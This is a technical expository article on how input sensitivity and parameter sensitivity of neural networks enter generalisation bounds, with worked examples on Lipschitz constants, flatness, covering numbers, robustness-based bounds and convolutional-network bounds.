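# Input Sensitivity and Parameter Sensitivity of Neural Networks in the Analysis of Generalisation

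## What are input sensitivity and parameter sensitivity?

A neural network takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes an output, such as a score for each possible label. The output also depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to fit a set of labelled examples. Input sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. Parameter sensitivity is how much the output (or the loss, a penalty for wrong outputs) changes when the weights change and the inputs stay fixed.

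Both quantities come up in attempts to explain generalisation, meaning good performance on data outside the training set. Petersen and Zech explain in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) that the classical guarantees, which depend roughly on the number of weights, become void when a network has more weights than training examples, as is often the case. Low sensitivity of some kind is a natural candidate for explaining why such networks can still generalise.

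Both ideas are old. By the early 1990s, researchers were adding noise to training inputs to improve generalisation. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the case for flat minima, weight settings around which the training loss varies slowly. The usual argument, as Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues recount in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), is that such weights can be written down with low precision, so the model has a short description. In *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Labatie cited seven papers that connect generalisation with sensitivity to perturbed signals and nine that connect it with sensitivity to perturbed weights.

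### The network and its losses

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input through layers in a fixed order. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$ to every entry, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer multiplies and adds but skips the ReLU. With $L$ hidden layers,

$$x^{(0)}=x,\qquad x^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(\ell-1)}x^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell-1)}\big)\ \text{ for } \ell=1,\dots,L,\qquad f(x;\theta)=W^{(L)}x^{(L)}+b^{(L)}.$$

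The symbol $\theta$ collects every entry of every matrix and bias vector, and "the weights" means all of $\theta$, biases included.

Suppose the training set holds $m$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, drawn independently from some unknown distribution, and let $\ell$ now stand for a loss function that compares an output with a correct label. The training loss and the expected loss are

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big),\qquad R(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big).$$

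The generalisation gap is $R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta)$. Computing $R(\theta)$ exactly requires knowing the data distribution, so practitioners estimate it on held-out test data. A useless network can also have a small gap. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input has zero input sensitivity and almost no gap.

### Two derivatives and two Lipschitz constants

Differentiating $f$ with respect to $x$ gives the input Jacobian, a matrix with one row per output and one column per input coordinate. For a standard ImageNet classifier, it has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but a ReLU network is piecewise affine in its input, so its input Jacobian exists at almost every $x$. Differentiating $f$ with respect to $\theta$ instead gives a matrix with one column per weight. The spectral norm of either matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch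 a vector. For very small perturbations, this is the output change per unit of perturbation in the worst direction.

A derivative describes one point. Lipschitz constants describe a whole set:

$$\mathrm{Lip}_x=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|f(x;\theta)-f(x';\theta)\|}{\|x-x'\|},\qquad \mathrm{Lip}_\theta=\sup_{\theta\neq\theta'}\ \sup_{x}\ \frac{\|f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta')\|}{\|\theta-\theta'\|}.$$

The input-Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}_x$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated set of inputs. The parameter-Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}_\theta$ is the largest ratio of output change to weight change over a stated set of weights, for inputs in a stated set. In *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), $\mathrm{Lip}_\theta$ appears as the Lipschitz constant of the "realization map", which takes a setting of the weights to the function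 those weights compute. This constant limits how much two such functions can differ when their weights are close.

$\mathrm{Lip}_x$ is a property of one trained network, whereas $\mathrm{Lip}_\theta$ is a property of a family of networks, even though their formulas look alike. $\mathrm{Lip}_\theta$ is usually infinite unless both the weights and the inputs are bounded.

### One neuron

The one-neuron network $f(x)=v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-b)$ has parameters $v=2$, $w=1$ and $b=0.5$. At $x=1$ the quantity inside the ReLU is $0.5$, so the neuron is on and the output is $1$. The derivative with respect to the input is $vw=2$. The derivatives with respect to the parameters are $vx=2$ for $w$, $-v=-2$ for $b$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5)=0.5$ for $v$.

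At $x=3$ the input derivative is still $2$, but the derivative in $w$ grows to $6$ and the derivative in $v$ to $2.5$. At $x=0.2$ the neuron is off and every derivative is zero. Setting $v=1$, $w=2$, $b=1$ gives the same function, and so the same input derivative everywhere, but at $x=1$ the derivatives in $v$, $w$ and $b$ are now $1$, $1$ and $-1$. Parameter sensitivity therefore depends on the parameter values as well as on the function they produce.

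Over all real inputs, the input-Lipschitz constant of this neuron is $2$. The neuron has no finite parameter-Lipschitz constant over all weights and inputs, because the derivative $vx$ grows without limit as $v$ or $x$ does. If we restrict the three weights to magnitude at most $2$ and the input to $[-1,1]$, and measure a weight change by its largest entry, the parameter-Lipschitz constant is $8$. This value is reached at $v=w=2$, $b=-2$, $x=1$, where the magnitudes of the three derivatives, $4$, $2$ and $2$, add up to $8$.

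Petersen and Zech prove general bounds of both kinds. For a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers, at most $d$ units in any layer (input and output included), $n$ weights in all, and every weight of magnitude at most $B\ge1$, they obtain

$$\mathrm{Lip}_x\le (Bd)^{L+1},\qquad \mathrm{Lip}_\theta\le (2Bd)^{L}\,n,$$

measuring all changes by their largest entry, with inputs in $[-1,1]$ for the weight bound. For the neuron with $B=2$ the formulas give $4$ and $16$ (the count $n=4$ includes an output bias, which the neuron lacks). The value $4$ is the true maximum of $|vw|$ in the box, and $16$ is twice the true $8$. Both bounds grow exponentially with depth, and for deep networks they can be very loose.

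### Four choices behind every measure

Researchers use "sensitivity", "smoothness", "sharpness" and "robustness" for quantities that differ in whether the input or the weights change, and in four other ways. Much apparent disagreement in this literature comes from confusing these quantities.

Sensitivity can be measured for the output or for the loss. With the training example $x=1$, $y=1$ and the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$, the neuron fits perfectly, so the derivative of the loss in $w$ is zero, although the derivative of the output in $w$ is $2$. The output's sensitivity still affects the curvature of the loss, whose second derivative in $w$ is $2\cdot 2^2=8$. The difference between the two sensitivities can be larger with other losses. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, raising an already high score for the correct class changes the output but leaves the loss near zero.

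A perturbation can also be either the worst possible or a typical one, and the difference is large in high dimension. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around the sharp solutions from their large-batch training runs rose steeply only within a small subspace (for example, 5% of the dimensions) and stayed relatively flat in most other directions. A random perturbation lies mostly outside such a subspace, while a worst-case search finds the steep directions. Work on flatness commonly uses both kinds of perturbation, sometimes in the same paper. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low training loss, and so penalises the worst direction. However, *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) points out that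 the generalisation bound motivating SAM is based on the average direction.

Input sensitivity can be measured locally or globally. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used a local measure, the norm of the input Jacobian near the training data. A Lipschitz constant over the whole input space is a global measure. According to *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026), computing it exactly is NP-hard already for two-layer ReLU networks, and for three layers even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so researchers use bounds instead. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small classifier on points in a square. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 in a dense search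 over a million points of the square. The product of the layers' own Lipschitz constants, which is a guaranteed upper bound, was 389.1. These three values are within a factor of three of each other, but for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the gap between the largest norm at sampled training images and the guaranteed bound reached about 40 orders of magnitude. With a gap that large, a theorem that uses the guaranteed bound and an experiment that reports the local norm hardly describe the same quantity.

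The last choice is the size of the perturbation. Derivatives describe infinitesimal changes. If $w$ and $v$ in the neuron increase by $0.1$ and $b$ decreases by $0.1$, the derivatives predict an output of $1.45$, but the true output is $2.1\times0.7=1.47$ because the weights multiply one another. For input changes, the prediction is exact as long as the neuron stays on, so moving $x$ from $1$ to $1.1$ gives the predicted $1.2$. Lowering $x$ from $1$ to $0.2$ switches the neuron off, and the output falls by $1$ instead of the predicted $1.6$.

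Adversarial robustness and flatness make these choices as follows.

| | Adversarial robustness | Flatness |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The input | The weights |
| Output or loss | Loss (or a wrong label) | Training loss |
| Worst case or average | Worst case for each example | Worst case in most definitions, a random perturbation in others |
| Where | Around each data point | Around one solution in weight space |
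| Size | Finite, from a stated set | Infinitesimal (curvature) or finite (a box or ball) |

The two entries for size under flatness are closely related. Keskar and colleagues measure sharpness as the largest relative rise in the training loss inside a small box around the solution. When the box is small enough, this measure tracks the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

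### One perturbation per example, or one for all

There is a further difference between the two sensitivities, and the table hides it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the adversarial loss as an average of maxima. Worst-case sharpness starts from a maximum of an average:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)\Big]\qquad\text{against}\qquad \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta+\varepsilon),y_i\big).$$

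In the adversarial loss, each example gets its own $\delta$. In the sharpness formula a single $\varepsilon$ has to serve every example at once.

The neuron shows how restrictive this is. At the training inputs $1$, $2$ and $3$, its outputs are $1$, $3$ and $5$. Shifting the inputs to $1.1$, $1.9$ and $3.1$ raises the first output, lowers the second and raises the third. No small change to $v$, $w$ and $b$ can do the same. The neuron stays on at all three inputs, so the new function is still a straight line there, and the changes in output must also lie on a line. A network with more weights than examples has far more freedom and may be able to move every training output in its own direction, but all the changes must still come from one vector $\varepsilon$.

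Some training methods relax this. 1-SAM, a variant studied in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024), computes a separate weight perturbation for each example in a batch. For the same radius, per-example sharpness is at least as large as shared sharpness, because the maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the maxima. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) therefore treats per-example sharpness as the stronger objective, and approximates it by reweighting the examples in the batch to save computation.

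Averaging can also hide large gradients at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradients of individual examples cancel to give an average of zero. This undermines attempts to derive a guarantee against adversarial inputs from a measure of curvature, because the guarantee concerns single examples, whose first-order terms need not be zero. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) constructs a network at a global minimum where such a guarantee is wrong by a factor of more than 210.

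### Why a proof has to count functions

If a network is fixed before the data are collected, its training loss is an average of $m$ independent numbers whose mean is the expected loss. The two are therefore likely to be close, by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that such an average is far from its mean. This argument fails for a trained network, because the choice of $\theta$ depends on the same sample. For example, if 1,000 people guess ten yes-or-no labels by flipping coins, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62%. Anyone who does has a training error of zero but an expected error of one half.

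The usual remedy is uniform convergence. Prove that the gap is small for every function that training could return, and it is small for the one it did return. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin review this approach in *Deep learning* (2021), where the class of candidates might be all functions that a given architecture can compute under given constraints on its weights. For a finite class of $N$ functions and a loss whose values span a range $C$, Hoeffding's inequality applied $N$ times shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

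$$|R-\hat R|\le C\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound grows slowly with the number of functions because that number appears inside a logarithm. With $C=1$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about $0.016$ for one function and $0.031$ for a million.

A network's weights vary continuously, so its class contains infinitely many functions and a bound that depends on $\log N$ can't be used directly. We can replace $N$ with the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. The distance between two functions is the largest difference in their outputs over all allowed inputs. For example, the constant functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ have covering number $10$ at $\epsilon=0.1$. We apply the finite bound only to the chosen functions. Any other function in the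 class differs from one of them by at most $\epsilon$ at every input, so if the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of output, its training loss and expected loss each differ from those of the chosen function by at most $K\epsilon$. The gap bound therefore holds for the whole class with $N$ equal to the covering number and an extra $2K\epsilon$ on the right-hand side. A smaller $\epsilon$ shrinks this extra term but increases the covering number.

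The remaining step is to bound the covering number, and a bound on either sensitivity is enough. If the input-Lipschitz constant is bounded, a function's values on a fine grid of inputs approximately determine its values elsewhere. A bounded parameter-Lipschitz constant means that small changes in the weights change the function only slightly, so the networks with weights on a fine grid approximate all the others.

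## Can low input sensitivity alone guarantee generalisation?

It can, but only with a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. The argument in its favour is short. Suppose the correct label at $x$ is $g(x)$, the trained network $f$ fits every training example exactly, and the two functions have input-Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_g$. If a test point $x$ lies within distance $r$ of a training point $x_i$, then $f(x_i)=g(x_i)$ and

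$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le|f(x)-f(x_i)|+|g(x_i)-g(x)|\le(L_f+L_g)\,r.$$

With both constants equal to $1$ and $r=0.05$, the error at $x$ is at most $0.1$. The argument does not depend on the weights or depth of $f$, so it applies to any learning method.

The difficulty is that a small $r$ requires too many training points when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose inputs lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The points within $0.05$ of a training point form a cube with side $0.1$, so at least $10^d$ training points are needed to cover every input. For $d=10$ that is ten billion. The MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but covering every input for $d=784$ would require at least $10^{784}$.

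### Counting the slowly varying functions

A better proof might need fewer examples. The covering number shows the best that uniform convergence can achieve. Let $L$ now denote a Lipschitz constant, and consider all functions from $[0,1]^d$ to $[-1,1]$ whose input-Lipschitz constant is at most $L$.

Cut the cube into $(L/\epsilon)^d$ cells with side $\epsilon/L$. Inside a cell, $f$ differs from its value at the centre by at most $\epsilon/2$. Rounding the central value to the nearest multiple of $\epsilon$ adds at most another $\epsilon/2$, so the resulting step function lies within $\epsilon$ of $f$ everywhere. It remains to count the step functions. The centres of neighbouring cells are $\epsilon/L$ apart, so the values there differ by at most $\epsilon$ and the rounded values by at most one step. If we fix the value in the first cell and then walk through the others from neighbour to neighbour,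 each new cell leaves three choices (one step down, no change, one step up). Therefore

$$\log N\le\Big(\frac{L}{\epsilon}\Big)^d\log 3+\log\Big(\frac{2}{\epsilon}+1\Big).$$

No choice of covering functions avoids the exponential growth. Cut the cube into cells with side $s$ slightly larger than $2\epsilon/L$, and in each cell place a tent with slope $L$ and height $Ls/2$ that points either up or down. Every pattern of ups and downs is a function in the class. Any two different patterns differ by $Ls>2\epsilon$ at the centre of some cell, so no covering function lies within $\epsilon$ of both. There are roughly $(L/2\epsilon)^d$ cells, and $\log N$ is at least $\log 2$ times the number of cells.

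The table below gives the two bounds for $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, with four tents along each axis. The last row uses the gap bound for finite classes with a loss range of $1$, whose square-root term falls to $0.1$ at $m=50\log N$.

| | $d=10$ | $d=784$ |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on $\log N$ | $1.1\times10^{10}$ | $1.1\times10^{784}$ |
| Lower bound on $\log N$ | $7.3\times10^{5}$ | $7\times10^{471}$ |
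| Examples needed if the lower bound were exact | $3.6\times10^{7}$ | $3.6\times10^{473}$ |

Halving $L$ divides the upper bound by about $2^d$, but in high dimension the count remains impractically large until $L$ is close to $\epsilon$. A function with $L=\epsilon$ varies by no more than $\epsilon$ over the whole cube. Most papers measure input changes by Euclidean length, which makes the problem harder because it enlarges the class of $L$-Lipschitz functions.

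### The least sensitive classifier

von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, turned low input sensitivity into a learning rule. The labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $f(x)$. Among all functions with $y_if(x_i)\ge1$ at every training point, the rule picks one with the smallest Lipschitz constant $L$. Since $f$ has to change by at least $1$ between a training point and the decision boundary, every training point is at least $1/L$ away from the boundary.

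With no further restriction on $f$, one solution is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. To see why, let $D$ be the distance between the closest two training points with opposite labels. Between them $f$ changes by at least $2$, so $L\ge2/D$. The function

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{negative points})-\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{positive points})}{D}$$

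reaches this minimum. Each distance changes by at most $1$ per unit of movement, and at a positive training point the first distance is at least $D$ while the second is zero. The sign of $f$ is the label of the nearest training point.

Minimising input sensitivity alone therefore leads back to a method that works only when test points have close neighbours in the training set. To avoid overfitting, von Luxburg and Bousquet suggest searching a smaller set of functions. If that set contains only linear functions, their rule becomes the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Generalisation then depends in large part on the choice of set, which limits which functions the method can return, regardless of how fast they change.

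### Cutting the input space into cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, found a route that covers the space of examples instead of the space of functions. Before seeing any data, divide the set of all possible examples into $K$ cells. A learning algorithm is $(K,\epsilon_S)$-robust if, whenever a training example and some other example share a cell, the trained function's losses on the two differ by at most $\epsilon_S$. The number $\epsilon_S$ may depend on the training set $S$. For a loss between $0$ and $C$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

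$$|R-\hat R|\le\epsilon_S+C\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The proof splits the gap into two parts. Within a cell, the average loss on new examples differs from the average training loss by at most $\epsilon_S$. Across cells, the share of the training set in each cell differs from the cell's probability, and the square root bounds the sum of these absolute differences. This sum is twice the largest deviation over all unions of cells. There are $2^K$ unions, so $K\ln2$ replaces the $\log N$ in the earlier bound.

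If the loss has Lipschitz constant $c$ as a function of the example, cells of diameter $\gamma$ give $\epsilon_S=c\gamma$. A $d$-dimensional cube contains $(1/\gamma)^d=(c/\epsilon_S)^d$ cells of that size, and separating examples by label multiplies this number further. The number of cells therefore grows exponentially with $d$, as before.

Xu and Mannor's bound on $\epsilon_S$ for neural networks does not depend on width. If the absolute incoming weights of every neuron sum to at most $\alpha$ and the activation function has slope at most $1$, the loss $|y-f(x)|$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1+\alpha^{\text{depth}}$. But for a given cell size, $K$ depends on the space of examples, so constraining the network can lower $\epsilon_S$ but not $K$.

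Low input sensitivity is not necessary for generalisation, although the same paper proves that a "weak" form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient. Weak robustness requires the average loss on almost all large test samples to be at most slightly above the average training loss, which is close to the definition of generalisation. It places no condition on neighbouring inputs. As *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out, a model that generalises well need not come from a robust algorithm in the original sense.

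Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, weakened the dependence on $K$. For the worst possible distribution the factor $\sqrt K$ is unavoidable, so their bound uses the training data to recognise easier cases. Let $T$ be the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and $\zeta$ the largest loss of the trained function. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

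$$R\le\hat R+\epsilon_S+\zeta\left((\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

Now $K$ appears only inside a logarithm. The main idea is to bound the total probability of the empty cells. This equals one minus the total probability of the occupied cells, so a lower bound on the latter gives an upper bound on the former, without a separate error for each empty cell. If the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, decay exponentially, $T$ grows only like a power of $\ln m$, whatever $K$ is.

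In one experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues divided the range of each pixel into ten intervals, which gives $K=10^{784}$ for MNIST. They report that $T$ is far smaller than $K$, as it must be, because 60,000 images cannot occupy more than 60,000 cells. But $\ln K$ is about $1{,}805$, and with $\delta=0.01$ and $\zeta=1$ the expression in the large brackets is above $1$ whenever $T$ is at least $4$. Images of ten different digits surely occupy at least four cells at that resolution, so the upper bound on the error rate is above $1$ and therefore uninformative.

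Coarser cells make the bracket smaller. When they projected each image to three numbers and divided those into intervals, the images of each real data set occupied fewer than 30 cells, which reduces the bracket to about $0.2$ for 60,000 examples. But each of the three numbers is a weighted average of the pixels with random positive weights, so a cell groups images by overall brightness. Images in the same cell can be very far apart, so a small Lipschitz constant no longer keeps $\epsilon_S$ small. The experiments compare $T$ with $K$ and leave out $\epsilon_S$. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* similarly notes that the new bound improves the statistical term but does not change the role of $\epsilon_S$.

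### A bound that uses the input Jacobian

A Lipschitz constant over the whole input space may be much larger than the sensitivity near the data. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) therefore based their generalisation bound in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* on the input Jacobian in a neighbourhood of each training point.

Suppose the network classifies $x_i$ correctly with margin $M$, and let $\gamma$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearest decision boundary. At the boundary another class ties with the correct one, so on the way there the margin has to fall from $M$ to zero. Per unit of movement, the difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the spectral norm of the Jacobian. Hence

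$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,\max_{\|x-x_i\|\le\gamma}\|J(x)\|},$$

where $J(x)$ is the input Jacobian at $x$. Sokolić and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with a different constant factor. They also give looser versions in which the product of the layers' spectral norms replaces the local maximum.

If every training point is farther than $\gamma$ from the boundary, cells of diameter $\gamma$ make the classifier robust with $\epsilon_S=0$, because any input that shares a cell with a training point gets the same prediction. Suppose further that the inputs lie on a $k$-dimensional manifold (a smooth curved surface with $k$ directions of movement) that $(A/\rho)^k$ balls of radius $\rho$ can cover, for some constant $A$. With $q$ classes, the theorem of Xu and Mannor then gives

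$$|R-\hat R|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln2\cdot q\,2^{k+1}A^k}{\gamma^k\,m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

for the error rate. Neither the width nor the depth of the network appears. If training halves the Jacobian norm around the data and leaves the margins unchanged, the guaranteed $\gamma$ doubles and the first term shrinks by a factor of $2^{k/2}$, which is $32$ for $k=10$. The theorem thus gives a strong reason to prefer the less sensitive of two networks that fit equally well. Whether the bound is below $1$ for either of them is a separate matter, and depends on $k$.

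### A smooth function that fits random labels

An example in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that the exponential is not an artefact of the proofs. The training inputs are drawn at random from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, every two of them are at least $1$ apart with high probability, as long as their number is at most polynomial in $d$. A sum of bumps, one at each training point, then fits any labels with a Lipschitz constant of order $1$.

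Cone-shaped bumps of radius one half make the calculation easy:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\max\big(0,\ 1-2\|x-x_i\|\big).$$

The bumps do not overlap, so $f(x_i)=y_i$ at every training point. For labels of $\pm1$, the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is $2$. With $d=784$ and $m=60{,}000$, the chance that any two training points are less than $1$ apart is below $10^{-33}$.

If the labels are chosen by coin flips, the squared training loss is zero. A new point almost certainly falls outside every bump, where $f(x)=0$ and the squared loss is $1$, so the generalisation gap is essentially $1$. Any theorem that assumes only a Lipschitz constant of $2$ and 60,000 examples applies to this function too, so it can't guarantee a small gap.

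The construction stores every training input and label, which takes $m(d+1)$ numbers. Bubeck and Sellke prove that models with far fewer parameters cannot fit noisy labels this smoothly. Their result also depends on a bound on parameter sensitivity.

A small Jacobian at the training points guarantees even less than a small Lipschitz constant. We can flatten the top of each bump so that $f$ equals $y_i$ within distance $1/4$ of $x_i$ and then falls to zero at distance $1/2$. This raises the Lipschitz constant to $4$, but the Jacobian is zero at every training point. It is also zero at almost every test point, since those lie outside the bumps. Measuring the Jacobian on both data sets would therefore show no input sensitivity, even though $f$ has memorised labels chosen by coin flips.

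Averaging the Jacobian over the whole input distribution does not solve the problem. Bubeck and Sellke show that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, because the steep parts occupy a tiny share of the space. This is why Sokolić and colleagues need the Jacobian's maximum over a neighbourhood. Their theorem also holds for the flattened bumps, but in that case $k=783$ and the bound is extremely large.

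Networks trained on real labels are not sums of bumps, and a local measurement of sensitivity may still be informative about them. In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) found that networks with lower input sensitivity tended to have lower test loss. The bumps show that such a correlation must come from some property of the networks, the training or the data that sensitivity alone does not capture.

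### How much does low intrinsic dimension repair?

Most settings of 784 pixels look like static, and the images of digits may lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If so, the exponent in these bounds should be the dimension of that surface. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of this dimension of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for the photographs in ImageNet, but they caution that it is unclear how accurate these figures are for such purposes.

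The theorems support the reply. The bound of Sokolić and colleagues contains $k$ rather than the number of pixels. Kawaguchi and colleagues analyse a case where $p$ of the $d$ input coordinates vary widely and the rest barely move. With cells of side $\nu$, the number of occupied cells grows like $(2/\nu)^{p+1}$, while the total number grows like $(2/\nu)^{d+1}$. Their bound adapts to the low dimension without requiring knowledge of which coordinates matter, but it is still exponential in $p$.

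Whether an exponent of 10 or 40 is small enough depends on the amount of data. If $m$ points are spread evenly over a $k$-dimensional cube, they fill a grid with $m^{1/k}$ cells along each axis. For 60,000 images and $k=10$, that is about three cells per axis. For the 14 million images that Bubeck and Sellke count in ImageNet and $k=40$, it is about one and a half. At that density, a typical test point has no training point meaningfully close to it.

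The Jacobian bound leads to the same conclusion. For MNIST, with ten classes and $k=10$, its first term is below $1$ only if $\gamma$ is at least $0.87A$. Every training image would then have to be almost $A$ away from the nearest decision boundary, where $A$ is the radius of a ball that covers the entire manifold. This is implausible for handwritten digits, because people confuse some of them. For 14 million images with 1,000 classes and $k=40$, the first term is about $10{,}000$ even at $\gamma=A$, and reducing it to $1$ would take $1.5\times10^{15}$ images.

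Low dimension also weakens the counterexample. The smallest Lipschitz constant of any function that fits a set of $\pm1$ labels is $2/D$, where $D$ is the distance between the closest two training points with opposite labels. For $m$ evenly spaced points in $k$ dimensions with coin-flip labels, $D$ is almost certainly the grid spacing, which shrinks like $m^{-1/k}$. The sensitivity needed to memorise random labels therefore grows like $m^{1/k}$. Going from a thousand points to a million multiplies it by 1,000 when $k=1$, by 2 when $k=10$ and by 1.2 when $k=40$. A low Lipschitz constant is therefore good evidence that a function on a line has not memorised noise, but hardly any evidence of this in forty dimensions.

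## Why do most generalisation bounds perturb the weights?

A uniform convergence bound must hold for every function that training could return, so the weights are the natural thing to perturb. A small change to the weights gives another network that training might have returned, while a small change to the input only evaluates the same function at a different point. Some proofs count the networks on a fine grid of weights. Others add random noise to the trained weights and rely on the network performing almost as well with the noise.

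### Counting networks by their weights

Suppose a network has $p$ weights and training keeps them within distance $r$ of a fixed starting point. If two settings of the weights in this ball are at most $\rho=\epsilon/\mathrm{Lip}_\theta$ apart, their outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every allowed input. Covering the ball to within $\rho$ therefore covers the functions to within $\epsilon$.

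A comparison of volumes shows how many points this takes. Choose points in the ball one at a time, each more than $\rho$ away from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every point of the ball now lies within $\rho$ of a chosen point. The small balls of radius $\rho/2$ around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $r+\rho/2$. Volume in $p$ dimensions grows as the $p$-th power of the radius, so there are at most $\big((r+\rho/2)/(\rho/2)\big)^p$ chosen points. Hence

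$$\log N\le p\,\log\Big(1+\frac{2\,r\,\mathrm{Lip}_\theta}{\epsilon}\Big).$$

With $p=10^6$ and $r\,\mathrm{Lip}_\theta/\epsilon=10^6$, the right-hand side is about 14.5 million. The corresponding number for slowly varying functions of 784 inputs was at least $7\times10^{471}$. Reducing the square-root term of the gap bound to $0.1$ now requires 725 million examples, which is more than most image data sets contain but no longer absurd.

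The input dimension still matters, because each input coordinate adds weights to the first layer and may raise $\mathrm{Lip}_\theta$, but it is no longer an exponent. The bound also depends only logarithmically on $\mathrm{Lip}_\theta$. Doubling $\mathrm{Lip}_\theta$ adds $p\log2$ to $\log N$, or about 5% in this example, whereas doubling the input-Lipschitz constant multiplied the earlier upper bound by about $2^{784}$. Even Petersen and Zech's very loose bound on $\mathrm{Lip}_\theta$ is good enough here. For ten hidden layers of width 1,000 and weights of magnitude at most $1$, their bound is about $10^{40}$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, using it raises the contribution of each weight to $\log N$ from 14.5 to about 95.

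This is consistent with the smooth function that memorised random labels, which stored 47 million numbers for 60,000 images. For networks with 47 million weights, at 14.5 per weight, the square-root term for 60,000 examples is about 75, which is too large for the bound to rule out memorisation.

### Convolutional networks

*Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) contains the cleanest use of this argument. A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image and applies the same weights at every position. A network with $L$ layers, $k\times k$ kernels and $c$ channels per layer therefore has $p=Lk^2c^2$ weights, however large the image is.

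In the basic version, inputs have length at most $1$ and each layer's matrix starts with spectral norm $1$. The distance between two networks is the sum, over layers, of the spectral norm of the difference between their matrices. Suppose the trained network lies within distance $\beta$ of its initialisation.

Take two such networks that differ only in layer $j$. The layers below $j$ deliver the same vector to both, and its length is at most the product of those layers' spectral norms. The difference in layer $j$ turns this vector into an error. The layers above can then stretch the error by at most the product of their own spectral norms. If layer $i$ has moved by $\beta_i$, its spectral norm is at most $1+\beta_i$, and

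$$\prod_i(1+\beta_i)\le e^{\sum_i\beta_i}\le e^{\beta}.$$

Changing the layers one at a time and adding up the errors shows that the outputs of any two networks in the ball differ by at most $e^\beta$ times their distance. This is a parameter-Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially, but the counting formula takes its logarithm. For $\beta\ge5$ and a loss with values in $[0,1]$ and Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, Long and Sedghi obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

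$$R\le\hat R+C\sqrt{\frac{p\,(\beta+\log\lambda)+\log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The number of pixels does not appear. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) contains a bound with similar scaling, in which the logarithm of the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants plays the role of $\beta$.

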